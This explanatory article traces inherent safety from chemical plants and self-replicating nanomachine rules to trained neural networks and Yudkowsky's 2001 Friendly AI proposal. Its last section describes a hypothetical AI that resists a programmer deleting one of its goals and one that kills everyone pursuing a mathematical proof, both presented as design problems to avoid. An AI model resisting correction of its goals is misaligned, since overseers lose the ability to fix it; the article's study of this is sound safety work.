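# Designed versus trained systems: inherent safety from replicators to neural networks

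## What is inherent safety, and what separates a designed system from a trained one?

Inherent safety is the engineering approach of removing or reducing a hazard through the design itself, so that safety does not depend on added guards or on people following procedures. Chemical engineers named the approach in the late 1970s, after a series of serious accidents at process plants. Other fields have since adopted it. Around 2000, nanotechnologists wrote inherent safety rules for self-replicating machines, and early writers on AI safety tried to copy those rules.

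Whether inherent safety can work for AI depends on how the AI is made. A designed system, such as a chemical plant, consists of parts that someone specified, each for a known purpose. A trained system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour mainly from numbers that a computer adjusted to fit data or rewards. An engineer can remove a hazardous part from a plant's design, but a trained system may have no design in which the hazard appears.

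### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the chemicals company ICI, gave a lecture in Widnes titled "What you don't have, can't leak". According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), Kletz challenged the practice of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material at plants, and questioned whether processes needed such high temperatures and pressures. Kletz wanted engineers, who had tended to accept the material and then surround it with safety systems, to ask first whether the plant needed it.

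His claim was more modest than his slogan. The engineering magazine CEP (2012) reproduced a passage from the printed lecture in which he asked only that designers make a small inventory one of their aims. Until then, he wrote, they had given the matter no conscious thought and had accepted whatever quantity the design called for. He did not propose a ban on large stocks, and he conceded that the search for alternative processes would take time and might often fail.

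The 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant, illustrates the case for inherent safety. The chemical was an intermediate, and storing it was convenient but not necessary. In an article quoted by Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, Kletz argued that if the plant had used up the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. By his account, many companies cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year.

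Engineers now group the methods of inherent safety under four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, bases its definition of inherently safer technology on the same four. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives plant examples of each. Minimising means keeping less of something dangerous. A European company that used phosgene, a toxic gas, to make fine chemicals stored many tons of it between one process and the next. It switched to a continuous process that starts up when the plant needs phosgene and feeds the gas directly to the point of use, without a storage tank. Substituting means using something less dangerous. Manufacturers of acrylate esters long used a reaction involving acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, which between them are flammable, toxic, corrosive and possibly carcinogenic.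 Most now start from propylene, which is also flammable but avoids the other hazards.

Moderating means using the same substance in a milder form. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water, which cut the distance a hazardous cloud would travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten. Simplifying means having fewer things to get wrong. A company making methyl acetate combined reaction and distillation in one column, reducing its major pieces of equipment from ten to three. This also removed the condensers, piping and flanges that had served the old units.

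### Guards, procedures and the word "safer"

Hendershot uses a lawn mower to show how the alternatives to inherent safety differ. A string trimmer cuts grass without a fast metal blade, which removes that hazard. A rotary mower keeps the blade but covers it with a deck, which engineers call a passive guard because it protects feet just by being there. A dead man's switch, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, is an active guard because it has to detect a condition and respond to it. Wearing steel-toed shoes is a procedural measure, and it works only if the operator remembers to put them on. The deck, the switch and the shoes are all add-on safety, since they leave the blade in place.

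Hendershot ranks inherent measures as usually the most reliable, followed by passive, active and procedural ones, but he insists that real plants need most of these at once because no design removes every hazard. The National Research Council points out that all controls can make a worst-case accident less likely, but inherent measures such as a smaller or milder inventory can also limit how bad it could be. If a site holds five kilograms of a gas, no more than five kilograms can escape, even if every alarm fails and no operator responds.

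A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither flammable nor poisonous but turned out to damage the environment. Water-based paint removes the fire risk of solvents, but microbes can grow in it, so the maker adds a biocide. For this reason engineers say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe". The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines a technology as inherently safer only in comparison with another technology and with respect to a named hazard.

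The same document holds that an inherently safer technology reduces hazards "permanently and inseparably", whereas added equipment only controls them. Hendershot writes in CEP that nobody can undo an inherent safety feature without changing the process. Many built-in safety features don't meet that standard. Van de Poel and Robaey (2017) observe in *Safe-by-Design* that people in synthetic biology often use "inherent safety" for locks such as the kill switch, a genetic mechanism that stops an engineered cell from functioning. The hazardous organism still exists, however, and mutation can disable the switch. They cite an estimate that about one cell in a million escapes such mechanisms.

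Some hazards can't be designed out because they come from the same property that makes a product useful. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. Hendershot finds it hard to imagine a way of making petrol that eliminates flammability, though a refinery can still hold less of it at any one time. Software valued for how much it can do may present the same problem.

Leaving something out is easiest before anyone has built the plant or promised the product to customers. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to drop reviews of safer alternatives at certain existing plants and require them for new processes instead, arguing that such reviews work best during design.

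### How a network gets its numbers

All of this assumes that somebody decides what each part should do. Dietterich (2025) describes the usual engineering sequence in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* Engineers define the conditions in which the system will operate, list the possible harms and decide what risk is acceptable. They break the requirements down into subsystems, components and subroutines, then verify that the result meets them. People who build machine-learning systems have traditionally started with data instead. They gather it from as many sources as possible, often reusing data collected for another purpose, and fit a model to it. Dietterich notes that they have no explicit specification of correct behaviour apart from the training data.

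The model is usually a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs a prediction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. Changing the weights changes what the network does, and training is the search for good weights. Training needs a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, and a procedure for reducing the loss. That procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

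One step is short enough to do by hand. Take a network with a single weight w, which computes y = wx, and a single training example, in which the input x is 2 and the right answer is 6. Let w start at 1. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2x(wx − 6), which comes to 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. Gradient descent subtracts the slope, scaled by a step size, from the old weight. With a step size of 0.1,

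new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

The network now outputs 5.2, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 0.64. A second step raises w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

People chose the form of the equation, the training example, the measure of error, the starting point and the step size, but gradient descent calculated the weight, 2.6, from them. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to 5.8 and the error would have grown. Leaving the weight to the calculation is harmless when there is only one, because anyone can see what w does. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and gradient descent adjusts them together. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such networks are so hard to understand internally that engineers cannot inspect them for errors or for gaps in the training data's coverage,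 although researchers are working on ways to extract explanations.

Developers of language models repeat this kind of step a huge number of times, in stages. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast amount of data, typically by guessing the next word of a text from the words before it. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

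Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The system produces an output or takes an action and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach skills and for post-hoc alignment, which is further training to change the behaviour of a model that already has its main abilities. At every stage, the developer supplies data or a reward, and the training procedure produces the weights.

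### Two kinds of architecture and four tests

When people speak of making an AI system safe through its architecture, they may mean the architecture of the neural network or that of the system around it. A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the number of units in each layer, and which units feed into which others. A system's architecture is the layout of everything around the network, including the inputs that reach it, the tools or motors its outputs can drive, the software that checks those outputs, and the means of switching it off. In a self-driving car, the network that recognises pedestrians is one component alongside the sensors, route-planning software and brakes.

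Designers choose both the system layout and the network layout, but with different effects. A system layout can remove a hazard in much the way Kletz had in mind, since a program with no connection to the brakes cannot apply them. A network layout limits which formulas training can reach but doesn't determine which one it reaches. For example, the equation y = wx rules out curves whatever the value of w, but it leaves open whether w ends up at 3 or −3, which is what matters in most applications.

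The chemical engineers' definitions suggest four tests for an architecture-level safety lever, meaning a feature of the design that does for a system what the missing tank did for the phosgene plant:

- The designer fixes it in advance.
- It blocks the hazard by a known mechanism.
- An inspector can check it by examining the design, without running the system to see what happens.
- It stays in place while the system is in use.

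The phosgene plant easily passes all four tests. Its engineers chose direct feed at the drawing stage, phosgene that is never stored cannot escape from storage, an inspector can see that there is no tank, and an operator cannot fill one by mistake. Steel-toed shoes fail the last test, as does a kill switch that a mutation can disable. The weight of 2.6 fails the first. A habit that a language model picks up in fine-tuning does poorly on all four. The developer hoped for it but did not set it, and further training may change it.

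These tests are somewhat less strict than Kletz's standard. Hendershot describes a runaway reaction that could reach 120 pounds per square inch in a vessel that can withstand 200. The vessel passes every test, yet the dangerous pressure can still arise. Some engineers call such a vessel inherently safer, and others call it a passive guard. Hendershot thinks the label doesn't matter much if the design is appropriate. That seems right for AI too, where reliable containment of a hazard would be welcome whatever it was called.

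### Varshney's translation

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for machine learning counterparts to four general strategies from the safety literature: inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. Only the first is inherent safety, so his list is broader than Kletz's four verbs. He was chiefly concerned with the hazard of not knowing whether the training data resemble the conditions of use. A model may rely on a quirk of its data, score well in testing, and then fail harmfully once the quirk is absent.

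Varshney illustrates inherently safe design with an airship that contains no hydrogen, rather than one that contains hydrogen and has equipment to prevent ignition. The counterpart in machine learning is to use only models that people can interpret, and to exclude input variables that do not causally affect the outcome. Someone who can interpret the model can find a quirk and remove it. Varshney accepts that these restrictions may reduce accuracy, at least on test data drawn from the same source as the training data.

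Safety reserves correspond to the extra strength a builder puts into a beam. Let θ be the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) the expected loss of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) the loss of the best model one could choose if θ were known. Ordinary training minimises average loss on the data at hand. A robust method instead limits the largest ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) across all θ under consideration, so that the model's loss is never too many times that of the best model for those conditions.

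Varshney proposes the reject option as a form of safe fail, comparable to a train's dead man's switch. When the model's confidence is low, it makes no prediction and a human operator takes over. A classifier's confidence is typically low near the boundary between two categories, but in regions with little or no training data the position of that boundary is close to arbitrary, so distance from it means little. Varshney therefore warns that rare combinations of features should always go to a person. The last category, procedural safeguards, includes software that guides non-specialists through setting up a system, and the publication of code and data for public audit. He considers publishing code alone insufficient because data drive the behaviour of these systems as much as the program does.

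Inherent safety translates least well to deep neural networks, the case that matters most here. Varshney lists them among the models so complex that people can hardly tell how they will react to a change in the data. Taken strictly, his inherently safe option is to use a different kind of model. A follow-up paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), does not count explaining a network's decisions afterwards as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the four strategies to self-driving cars, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins.

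## How were replicators to be made incapable of running away?

Chemical engineers in the 1970s had existing plants to worry about, but nobody had built a replicator, a machine that can build a copy of itself. The nanotechnologists who worried about replicators could therefore still leave out anything that looked dangerous. The machines they had in mind were microscopic and would multiply to useful numbers before assembling products molecule by molecule. The multiplying was hazardous because if every machine makes one copy an hour, a single machine becomes about a thousand in ten hours and about a trillion in forty.

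### From Drexler's warning to the Monterey workshop

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces scientists' concern about self-reproducing machines to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. He expected such machines to relieve humanity's economic difficulties if people used them wisely, and to lead quickly to ecological disaster if they did not. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start it, according to a passage reproduced on the website of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation he founded.

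Foresight's members discussed safeguards throughout the 1990s. On 19–21 February 1999, Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules. Drexler took part, as did Ralph Merkle, who had designed several replicators on paper. Their precedent was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists had followed voluntarily.

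The group was still debating whether its draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000 and alarmed the public about self-replicating technology. According to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the group invited Joy to a session the following month, and he suggested using insurance requirements to give developers a financial reason to comply. Neil Jacobstein, who led the revisions, worked the comments into version 3.7, which Foresight then posted online for open review.

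The central requirement of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Some of the other rules are procedural, such as keeping audit trails and supplying the technology only to developers who accept the rules. The more original ones concern the machine itself. They recommend that replicators depend on broadcast instructions and an artificial substance, and that they have encrypted blueprints, control signals that run through the whole device, and termination dates. They also discourage letting replicators evolve.

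Freitas and Merkle quote a list of what a runaway replicator would need, from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks of the technology. The machine would have to move through its environment. It would also need a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, a complete blueprint with a computer to interpret it, a metabolism to break random chemicals down into usable feedstock, and the means to turn that feedstock into new machines. All of this would have to fit into one small package. A designer can prevent runaway copying by reliably removing any one of three things: the blueprint and its computer, the metabolism, or the means of making new machines.

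### No blueprint on board

The mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical replicators, the lunar factories in a 1980 NASA study and Drexler's first designs all carried a full set of plans, as living cells do. A broadcast architecture leaves these plans out of the machines. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, a central computer stores and runs the program and sends simple commands to many simple machines, for example as pressure waves through the surrounding liquid. The machines carry out each command as it arrives. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell's nucleus sending chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins to order and hold no plans of their own.

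Merkle reached this design in stages during 1992. In his first version each machine still had a computer, and broadcasting only reduced the memory it needed, because it had to store only enough instructions to last until the next transmission. By the end of the year he had moved the computing out of the machines altogether. Freitas and Merkle quote him calling the simplified machines "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret a command such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. He gave smaller size and simplicity as the benefits. Freitas and Merkle list inherent safety third among the architecture's advantages, after simplicity and the ease of switching the machines to a new product. A manufacturer would therefore have had reasons to adopt the design even without caring about grey goo.

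The rule blocks copying at the first step. A machine that escapes still has its arms, but it has no instructions for building anything, and it stops when the transmission stops. In designs that also use the pressure waves for power, it loses its energy supply. The rule does well on the four tests for an architecture-level safety lever: the designer fixes the feature in advance, the mechanism is easy to understand, an inspector can check that the machine has no memory for a blueprint, and the machine cannot develop one in use.

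The architecture cannot prevent someone else from transmitting instructions to the machines. Jacobstein therefore pairs it with encrypted instructions, which would make the machines harder for an intruder to take over without the key. Security then depends partly on people keeping the key secret, which is an ordinary procedural safeguard.

### A part the machine cannot make

The vitamin architecture makes a replicator depend on a part that it cannot manufacture and that someone must supply before it can complete a copy. Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin part, after the nutrients that the body needs but cannot make. Their proposed assembler, a molecular machine that builds with hydrocarbons, would by one way of counting need only acetylene and one kind of vitamin molecule. If the vitamin does not exist in nature, an escaped machine may find plenty of acetylene and still be unable to finish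 a copy.

The vitamin has to be artificial for this to work. Some parasitic microbes take all their amino acids from the host, yet they still spread because there are always more hosts. Dependence on a substance contains a replicator only where that substance is missing, so the Guidelines call for fuels or "vitamins" that occur in no natural environment. An inspector can check the machine against this rule by listing what it can make. Checking that nature contains no workable substitute is harder, because the inspector would have to rule one out everywhere the machine might reach.

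One scheme for building tiny robot arms combines the vitamin and broadcast architectures. The arms sit on two facing surfaces and assemble more arms, so their number doubles repeatedly until both surfaces are full. The parts come from a separate lithographic process, and the power and control signals come from outside. Freitas and Merkle consider this scheme inherently very safe. It shows that exponential growth is not dangerous by itself, because the growth stops when the parts run out or somebody cuts the power.

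### Broken pieces and expiry dates

A part separated from a replicator might keep working. An arm could snap off with its motor and controller intact and go on fastening parts together, or a thief could remove it to use in a less careful design. The Guidelines recommend routing control signals throughout the device so that no subassembly works on its own. A detached arm then stops working because its signals have to pass through the rest of the machine. This rule doesn't limit what the whole machine can do, so it can only supplement the broadcast and vitamin rules.

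Whether a termination date limits how long copying can continue depends on what the copies inherit. If each new machine starts a fresh thirty-day countdown, every machine expires but the line goes on forever, as with mortal animals. A calendar date shared by all the machines would end the whole population at once. A counter that falls by one in both parent and copy at each replication would also stop the copying. If it started at twenty, one ancestor could give rise to at most about a million machines. But a clock or counter can break, as the genetic kill switch can, so a termination date is better classed as add-on safety, even though it is inside the machine.

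### Copies that cannot evolve

All of these features could disappear if replicators evolved. A machine that by chance lost its dependence on the vitamin would outbreed the others as soon as the vitamin ran short. Freitas and Merkle give three conditions that together suffice for evolution: things multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and the resemblance is inexact. A replicator meets the first two by its nature, so the designer has to work on the third.

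The Guidelines ask that any device carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it in such a way that a copying error randomises it. Some invented numbers show why this would help. Suppose the machine stores its blueprint in blocks of 128 bits, each scrambled separately by a good block cipher. If a copying error flips one bit of a scrambled block, unscrambling it gives something with no useful resemblance to the original, in effect a random choice from the 2^128 possible blocks. Suppose also that one possible block in every 2^40 would give a machine that works. The chance that the damaged blueprint still works is then

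1/2^40 ≈ 9 × 10^−13,

or roughly one in a trillion.

Without encryption, the same error changes one bit of the plan and leaves the other 127 as they were, so a strut might come out slightly too long. If one such change in a hundred leaves a working machine, working mutants are about ten billion times more common than with encryption. They also closely resemble the original. Some may copy themselves a little faster, become more numerous, and mutate again. Selection builds up large changes through many small steps like these, each of which leaves something viable. With an encrypted blueprint, every further step would again have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, and being near a good design would not improve the odds.

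Machines that keep doubling could still produce a working mutant, though, even if only one flipped bit in a trillion leaves a machine that works. If one copy in a million contains a flipped bit, we would expect one working mutant in about 10^18 copies, which a single machine could produce in sixty doublings. Encryption therefore works best alongside a limit on numbers, such as a shortage of vitamins. The type of cipher matters too. Stream ciphers combine the plan with a sequence of random-looking bits, so an error in one bit of the stored version changes exactly one bit of the plan. A replicator with that kind of encryption could evolve almost as if it had none.

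Freitas and Merkle also describe a checksum, a number that the machine calculates from its instructions and compares with the expected value before it builds anything. If the two differ, the machine halts construction or marks itself for disposal. A checksum is easier to arrange than encryption, but in Hendershot's terms it is an active guard, whereas encryption needs no detector because a damaged blueprint no longer describes a machine.

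Neither method catches a fault that is passed on outside the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same defect, even if the instructions were unchanged. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. If such defects helped a machine to copy itself, selection could act on them however well the designer had protected the blueprint. Yudkowsky wanted designers to audit a replicator against the mutations it was likely to suffer, which is a much bigger job than confirming that it uses encryption.

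The ordinary brittleness of machines might have helped designers. Von Neumann wanted to understand how machines could grow more complicated over generations, so he gave his replicator a very general ability to build things and made it able to survive some mutations. Freitas and Merkle reason that an engineer who does not want evolution can drop those requirements and build something simpler. They quote Drexler's view that building a system able to evolve would be a "distinct and challenging goal". On this view, a nanotechnologist would be very unlikely to build an evolving replicator by accident.

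This argument holds only for a designed system. Organisms tolerate small changes because they evolved through small changes, each of which left a living organism. A designer usually arrives at a precise arrangement without such intermediate steps, and small errors break the machine. Freitas and Merkle observe that a replicator produced by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves a design through repeated mutation and selection, would tolerate small changes as organisms do. Two replicators could therefore meet the same specification but differ in how readily they evolve, if an engineer designed one and an evolutionary algorithm produced the other.

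### 137 ways to restrict a replicator

The Guidelines cover only a few of the choices open to a designer. Freitas and Merkle identified 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ and sorted them into twelve groups under four headings: inputs, structure, function and outputs. Since most properties can take several values, this scheme allows for more than 10^70 theoretical kinds of replicator.

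Many of a replicator's properties affect its safety. The preferred design uses central control, even though local control is more robust, and avoids giving replicators sexes, since the exchange of genes is a major driver of evolution in nature. Replicators of different kinds should be unable to swap instructions. A replicator is also considered less safe the more it can learn from varied sources in its environment. Limiting such learning is sensible for a machine that is supposed to stay as its designer left it, but it would rule out most of what makes a trained system useful.

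Freitas and Merkle also conclude from the map that a designer could combine dozens of safeguards and make malfunction arbitrarily unlikely. This is true if the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times would then all fail together once in 10^20 times. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single mistake in the shared design software disables all ten, the risk is about one in a million, and an eleventh safeguard designed with the same software would hardly change it. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that some of the map's dimensions depend strongly on one another, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming independence.

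They also use "inherently safe" differently from the chemical engineers, to describe a replicator that by its design cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. Jacobstein retreats from this absolute standard, saying that no technology is absolutely safe and that such designs are inherently safe compared with ones that lack redundant layers of built-in controls. The comparison brings him closer to the chemical engineers' "safer", but they would usually call redundant controls add-on safety. The missing blueprint and the missing vitamin fit the original idea of inherent safety better than redundant controls do.

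### A factory in place of a replicator

By 2004 Drexler had concluded that manufacturers did not need free-standing replicators. He and Phoenix argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. Replicators had always been attractive because production equipment could make more production equipment, so capacity would grow exponentially. Early proposals assumed that this required small machines that each copied themselves. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed nanofactories, in which many tiny machines work together in fixed positions. Ordinary industry is similar in that machine tools make the parts for more machine tools, without any single tool having to copy itself.

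A nanofactory would lack most of what a runaway replicator needs. It could not move about, use natural resources or undergo incremental mutation. The fabricators inside it would do nothing once removed or unplugged, like a light bulb pulled from its socket, in Jacobstein's comparison. The factory could also be simpler than a free-living replicator, which has to fit a protective shell, a metabolism, a blueprint and a computer into a microscopic body. A factory can receive purified feedstock and power from outside and share one large computer among all its machines. Freitas and Merkle likewise expect medical devices to be smaller and more efficient if a factory makes them than if they also have to reproduce inside the patient.

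This is the closest nanotechnology came to following Kletz's advice to ask first whether the plant needs the dangerous material. The answer was no, because manufacturers wanted productivity and could get it without autonomous copying. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, the safer design would also be more efficient, so there would be no safety tax, meaning performance, money or time given up for safety. The efficiency claim is plausible, but it compares two kinds of machine that nobody has built.

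### Accidents and deliberate misuse

These rules only restrain people who want to follow them. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could use advanced nanotechnology to build a dangerous replicator, but they thought it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They were more concerned about other weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw no risk that molecular manufacturing would create grey goo by accident, but it worried about blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists, and noted how many people write computer viruses. An inherently safe factory can still make products that people misuse. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, lists nanofactories among the machines that could build replicators.

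Designing replicators to be safe does not stop someone from building a dangerous one, so advocates of inherent safety turned to law. Freitas had proposed in 2000 an international moratorium on autonomous foraging replicators built as non-biological hardware, and Phoenix and Drexler agreed that governments should prohibit them. A ban on these machines alone is probably easier to defend than a ban on all nanotechnology, but it still has to be enforced. The Foresight Institute warned that a 99.99 per cent effective ban on nanotechnology would leave development to the remaining 0.01 per cent. The same problem applies to a ban on replicators, since a single successful one might be enough to cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

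Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He suggests monitoring the environment and developing an artificial immune system to disable hostile replicators. Such defences might also need to multiply quickly. According to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that nanotechnologists had moved away from self-replication largely for political reasons, and that defenders would still need it. Joy thought a protective nanotechnology shield would be too dangerous to deploy. As a compromise, Jacobstein proposes a defensive replicator that is not autonomous, so the broadcast and vitamin rules would still apply. He also admits that an attacker might turn an immune system against what it protects, as in autoimmune disease.

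### What experience can say about the rules

Nobody has tested the rules on the machines they were written for. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines in June 2000. Dyson thought the Guidelines might be a bit too cautious but could be relaxed later. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. Freitas and Merkle report that the version that became law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Twenty years later, researchers were still comparing basic designs. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* (2023), from a workshop in San Francisco, presented proposals for a molecular printer, a molecular "breadboard" and a method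 of building molecular machines like Lego.

Living things provide indirect evidence. People have long used replicators such as yeast and farm animals, and since 1982 a drug company has used engineered bacteria to make human insulin. Freitas and Merkle took this record as a reason for confidence. When Freitas repeated the argument in 2006, he made an exception for invasive species, which can do severe damage before an ecosystem adapts to them. Experience with existing replicators is therefore little guide to how a new one will behave. Experiments in which researchers deliberately make an organism dependent on something are more informative.

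Freitas and Merkle describe a therapeutic gut bacterium from which genetic engineers had removed the gene for making thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA. The bacterium survives in the gut, where thymidine is available, and dies within 72 hours outside it. This vitamin architecture in a living cell is fairly robust because a small mutation cannot easily restore a whole missing gene. The bacterium might still acquire a replacement gene from another species, since bacteria exchange DNA freely. Thymidine also occurs in nature, so the barrier fails wherever the bacterium finds enough of it.

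Even a low survival rate matters because bacteria are so numerous. Van de Poel and Robaey cite an escape rate of one cell in a million for genetic safety locks. A litre of dense culture can contain around 10^12 cells, so spilling it would release about a million survivors at that rate. Any one of them could start a new population, so a lock that works on 99.9999 per cent of cells may only delay an escape.

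Genetic engineers can come closer to the Guidelines by making a bacterium depend on a synthetic amino acid that no organism produces. This is possible because the genetic code is redundant. Genes encode proteins in three-letter words called codons. There are 64 codons but only twenty standard amino acids, plus a signal to stop, so different codons can have the same meaning. An engineer can replace every instance of one codon with a synonym, leaving the proteins unchanged, and then give the freed codon a new meaning. With some added molecular machinery, the cell inserts the synthetic amino acid wherever that codon appears. The engineer then places the codon in genes the bacterium needs to survive. Without a supply of the amino acid, the cell can no longer complete the proteins those genes encode.

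Putting the codon into several essential genes makes escape harder, because a mutation that repairs one gene leaves the others broken. If each repair occurred independently in one cell in a million, three at once would occur in one cell in 10^18. The safeguards can still share a weakness, as in the ten-safeguard example. A single mutation in the cell's reading machinery might insert an ordinary amino acid wherever the special codon appears, and all the safeguards would fail at once if the proteins tolerated the change. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing positions where only the synthetic amino acid fits.

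This is a demanding test of the vitamin rule because the organism keeps mutating, whereas the nanotechnologists hoped their replicators would not. The test does not cover termination dates or broadcast control of nanomachines.

Engineered bacteria also complicate the idea that only a designed system can have inherent safety. Bacteria evolved through small changes that were kept when they worked, much as gradient descent shapes a neural network. Yet an engineer can remove the gene for making thymidine or reassign a codon, and can check the change by reading the DNA. Engineers can do this without understanding the whole bacterium because biologists know what many individual genes do, and because each codon has a known meaning that is almost the same in every organism. No comparable code gives the meaning of each weight in a neural network, so any counterpart to the vitamin or the missing blueprint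 would have to work in some other way.

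## What happened when similar design rules were written for AI?

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, issued its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a counterpart to the nanotechnologists' rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worried about prion-like defects in replicators, explained the reasoning behind the guidelines in a book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, including systems that have become able to make and carry out their own plans.

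When Yudkowsky circulated a draft in April 2001, the Foresight Institute posted a notice on its website describing it as the first specific proposal for design features that would make an AI benevolent. Drexler later wrote a sentence praising the finished version. Like the rules for replicators, the proposal concerned machines that nobody had built. Yudkowsky (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, told a journalist that the Singularity Institute had no code and was asking for money to start writing some.

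Foresight's approach was to make a replicator safe by leaving out something it needs, as the broadcast and vitamin architectures do. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he expected such solutions to fail in the long term. He was planning for an AI that could understand and rewrite its own program, and such an AI might put back whatever the designer had left out. He therefore tried to remove the AI's motive for harm, not its ability to cause it. In his letter he complained that press coverage had missed this point: "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do".

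### One goal at the top

Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a single top goal, Friendliness. Every other goal would be a subgoal, desirable only because the AI predicted that it would serve the top one. Self-improvement, for example, would be worth pursuing because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. If the AI learned that an improvement would make it less Friendly, it would no longer have a reason to pursue that improvement.

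Yudkowsky's scheme was meant to prevent disasters like one in which an AI is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computers for the task. Under the scheme, the proof has value only as a way of helping people, so a plan that kills them has none. The AI never finds the plan desirable, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule it.

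The AI would have to check whole chains of prediction, not only the separate links. Suppose setting off a fire alarm usually empties a building, and emptying a building usually saves people from a fire. Setting off the alarm when there is no fire still empties the building but saves nobody. An AI that valued each step just because it usually leads to the next would set off alarms even when there was no fire.

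Programmers could also spoil the arrangement by taking shortcuts. To get the AI to concentrate on improving itself, they might make self-improvement an independent goal and rank it above Friendliness. Yudkowsky considered this a mistake because the programmers wanted the AI to improve itself only so that it could benefit humanity later. He wanted the AI's goals to depend on one another as the programmers' reasons did.

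### Goals the AI could be wrong about

A single top goal is dangerous if the programmers get it wrong. Yudkowsky showed why with an AI that has three goals and is certain of all of them. A programmer tries to delete the third. The AI predicts that if it allows the change, its future self will pursue only two of its current goals, so it resists.

To avoid this, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. A programmer's correction would then count as evidence, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. He called this external reference semantics. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the feature becomes necessary once an AI can resist changes to its goals.

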